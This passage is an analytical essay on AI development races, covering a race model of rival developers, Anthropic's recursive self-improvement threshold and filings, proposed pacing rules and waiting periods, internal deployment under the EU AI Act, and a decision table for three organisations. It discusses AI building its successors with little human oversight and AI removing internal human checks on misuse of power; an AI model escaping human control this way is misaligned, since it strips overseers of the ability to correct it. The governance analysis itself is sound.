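Nobody can measure μ or e for real developers, so only the comparisons matter. In this table, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk of disaster, and the risk falls as skill matters more relative to cutting corners. For two hostile teams that know each other's capability, raising μ from 1 to 4 lowers the risk from 67% to 23%.

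Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. But AI developers already know a lot about their own models and can't forget it, so the last two columns are more relevant to whether they should be open. When enmity is 0.5, publishing everyone's capabilities reduces the risk. When enmity is 1, publishing makes no difference at this μ and increases the risk at a higher μ. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on how much rivals distrust one another.

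### What a secure leader can afford

The model also supports the argument that a secure leader can take more care. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to keep the second team from overtaking it. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing a level just under 0.2. That gives it nearly a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to a victory for the leader, since it values that at nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could win only by taking no precautions.

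The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, e, capped at 1. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% risk of disaster, a lead of 0.6 leaves 40%, and a lead of 1 leaves none.

Halving enmity raises the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead does. With a lead of 0.3, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. These measures don't require anyone to fall behind, so rivals have less reason to resist them.

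The model gives weaker support for trying to get ahead, because its teams receive their capabilities by chance and can't work to improve them. If two developers both work to become more capable and improve by the same amount, neither the gap between them nor the risk changes. A real leader would also have to know that it was ahead and would stay ahead long enough to use the lead. Since GPT-4, the top model on Epoch AI's index has typically kept its place for only about seven weeks.

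A real leader may also use its advantage for something other than safety. In the model, a team gains nothing from winning by a larger margin, so it puts all of its spare lead into precautions. But a company can use a larger margin to win customers, and its investors may expect it to.

If a leader is secure enough to take its time because its rivals can't threaten it, they probably can't restrain it either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, includes AI-enabled autocracies among the "grand challenges" that rapid progress could bring. AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, bringing a series of hard-to-reverse decisions. If a century of progress took ten years, a parliament that takes two years to pass a law would be responding to what used to be 20 years of change.

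Amplification may also remove a check inside the organisation. Anyone who wants to misuse a company or an agency normally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If AI does 90% of the work, a tenth as many people have to agree. The check is still needed when the current leaders have good intentions, because their successors may not share them.

An organisation that seeks a lead for everyone's benefit should therefore accept limits on its own power before it has the lead, while others can still enforce them. Anthropic's plan to go public shows how hard this is to arrange. The company set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep it to its mission. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company and, together with employees, can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like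 a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

### Thresholds and waiting periods in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. In its first amended filing, the company said it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

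Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Judging by expected progress also makes sense for a safety threshold, because if precautions take six months to prepare, a company that waits until a model has doubled the pace will be six months late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and the company that made it also wrote the threshold.

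The threshold covers recursive self-improvement. By Mowshowitz's account of the original filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve this and "close the loop", and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. But in the first amendment, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report on the filing (Yang, 2026), Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

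In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools matter because a government can't enforce a slower pace if it can't measure it. The letter would matter less to the companies if they no longer needed the people who signed it.

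In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require developers to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and it would let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

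The wait would lengthen the feedback loop. In the earlier example with an R of 1.5 and a six-month delay, an extra improvement of 1% could grow to at most 2.25% in a year. Adding 60 to 90 days to each round would lower that limit to between 1.7% and 1.8%. Gains would still compound, but people would have two or three months to test the model before it helped to design its successor.

A developer that waited two or three months alone would take a serious risk, because the typical model has stayed in first place for less time than that, and a rival that kept going could be ahead by the next release. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will host evaluators but won't adopt the rest of the pacing plan unless the whole industry does. In the race model, a rule that binds every team prevents the second team from winning by cutting its precautions, so the leader no longer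 has to cut its own. The rule works only if it covers all serious competitors, including those in other countries.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The charge is plausible for fixed costs. If assessments and outside tests cost $20 million a year, a company that earns $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one that earns $100 million would spend 20%. Anthropic also already has in-house evaluators, so the requirement would change less for it than for a competitor that has none.

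The charge applies less well to the waiting period. It would apply when a developer has built a much stronger model, so it should slow the leaders most and give followers time to catch up. A law could also exempt small developers from the expensive assessments. The heads of several rival companies supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but this doesn't settle the matter, because large companies can share both an honest concern and a commercial interest.

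### AI that stays inside the company

Rules that apply only once a company releases a model would miss much of this loop. Pistillo (2026) reports in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A developer could also use its best model to build others without ever releasing it. Pistillo calls it an open question whether, and how far, the European Union's AI Act covers such use.

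There are good arguments that the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that developers use internally. The Act covers providers that put an AI system into service in the EU, wherever they are based, and it defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". So the Act may apply if a developer gives staff in its Paris office access to an unreleased system. The European Commission's guidelines also count some models used for internal processes as being on the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes a company's own model from the duties on general-purpose models if its use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights.

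The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers AI that an organisation develops and uses only for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service or onto the market. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal use unless scientific research is the system's sole purpose. A research model that also drafts the company's contracts would not meet that condition. It is less clear whether designing next year's commercial model counts as *scientific* research.

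If the EU AI Act covers internal models, the provider of one powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, including before any release. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories must also report how they have used a model to develop other models. California's SB 53, by contrast, explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

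The Act also applies to organisations that use AI systems, so a laboratory in the EU isn't exempt just because it rents its models. Its obligations depend on how it uses them. The director's image reader would probably qualify for the research exemption if the laboratory built it only to study malaria, but a tool that ranks job applicants would not.

### One expected gain, three decisions

Even where the law allows a toolmaking project, organisations that expect the same gain from it can reasonably make different choices. Suppose a project reduces output by 10% for one year and then raises it by 20% in each of the next two, for a net gain of 30% of a year's output. A profit-seeking firm, a small charity and a safety-minded AI developer all expect this gain, but each also has other considerations to weigh.

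| Organisation | Net gain from the project, in years of output | What else it counts | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking firm | +0.3 | 5% chance of a failure that costs it a year's output: −0.05 | +0.25 | Build, and keep the tools secret |
| Small charity | +0.3 | Benefit to five similar charities if it publishes: +1.0 | +1.3 | Build and publish |
| Safety-minded AI developer | +0.3 | Added risk of a catastrophe: −0.5 | −0.2 | Wait, or find a safer way to build |

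The firm goes ahead because it counts only its own losses. If the failure would also cost its customers the equivalent of ten years of the firm's output, the expected harm to them is 0.5 years of output, and society is better off without the project. Liability law could change the firm's decision by making it pay for that harm.

The charity wants a vaccine to be found, no matter who finds it. If it publishes its tools, five charities of the same size each get half the benefit, or 10% more output for two years. Together, they gain a year of one charity's output. The charity should therefore publish even if doing so loses it a grant worth 0.2 years of output. If the tools relied on records that patients had agreed to share only with this charity, it could publish the programs but not the records.

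The AI developer has the hardest choice. Suppose it expects to gain 0.3 years of output by rushing the project, but thinks that rushing raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. If it considers a catastrophe as bad as losing 1,000 years of its own output, the expected loss is 0.5 years, and it should wait. But if it also believes that a lead would let it lower the risk from less careful rivals by 0.03 points, rushing gains it another 0.3 years. The net gain is then 0.1 years, and it should go ahead.

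Nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The jobs and shares of the developer's staff may also depend on the estimate, so the developer should let outsiders check it before the project starts.
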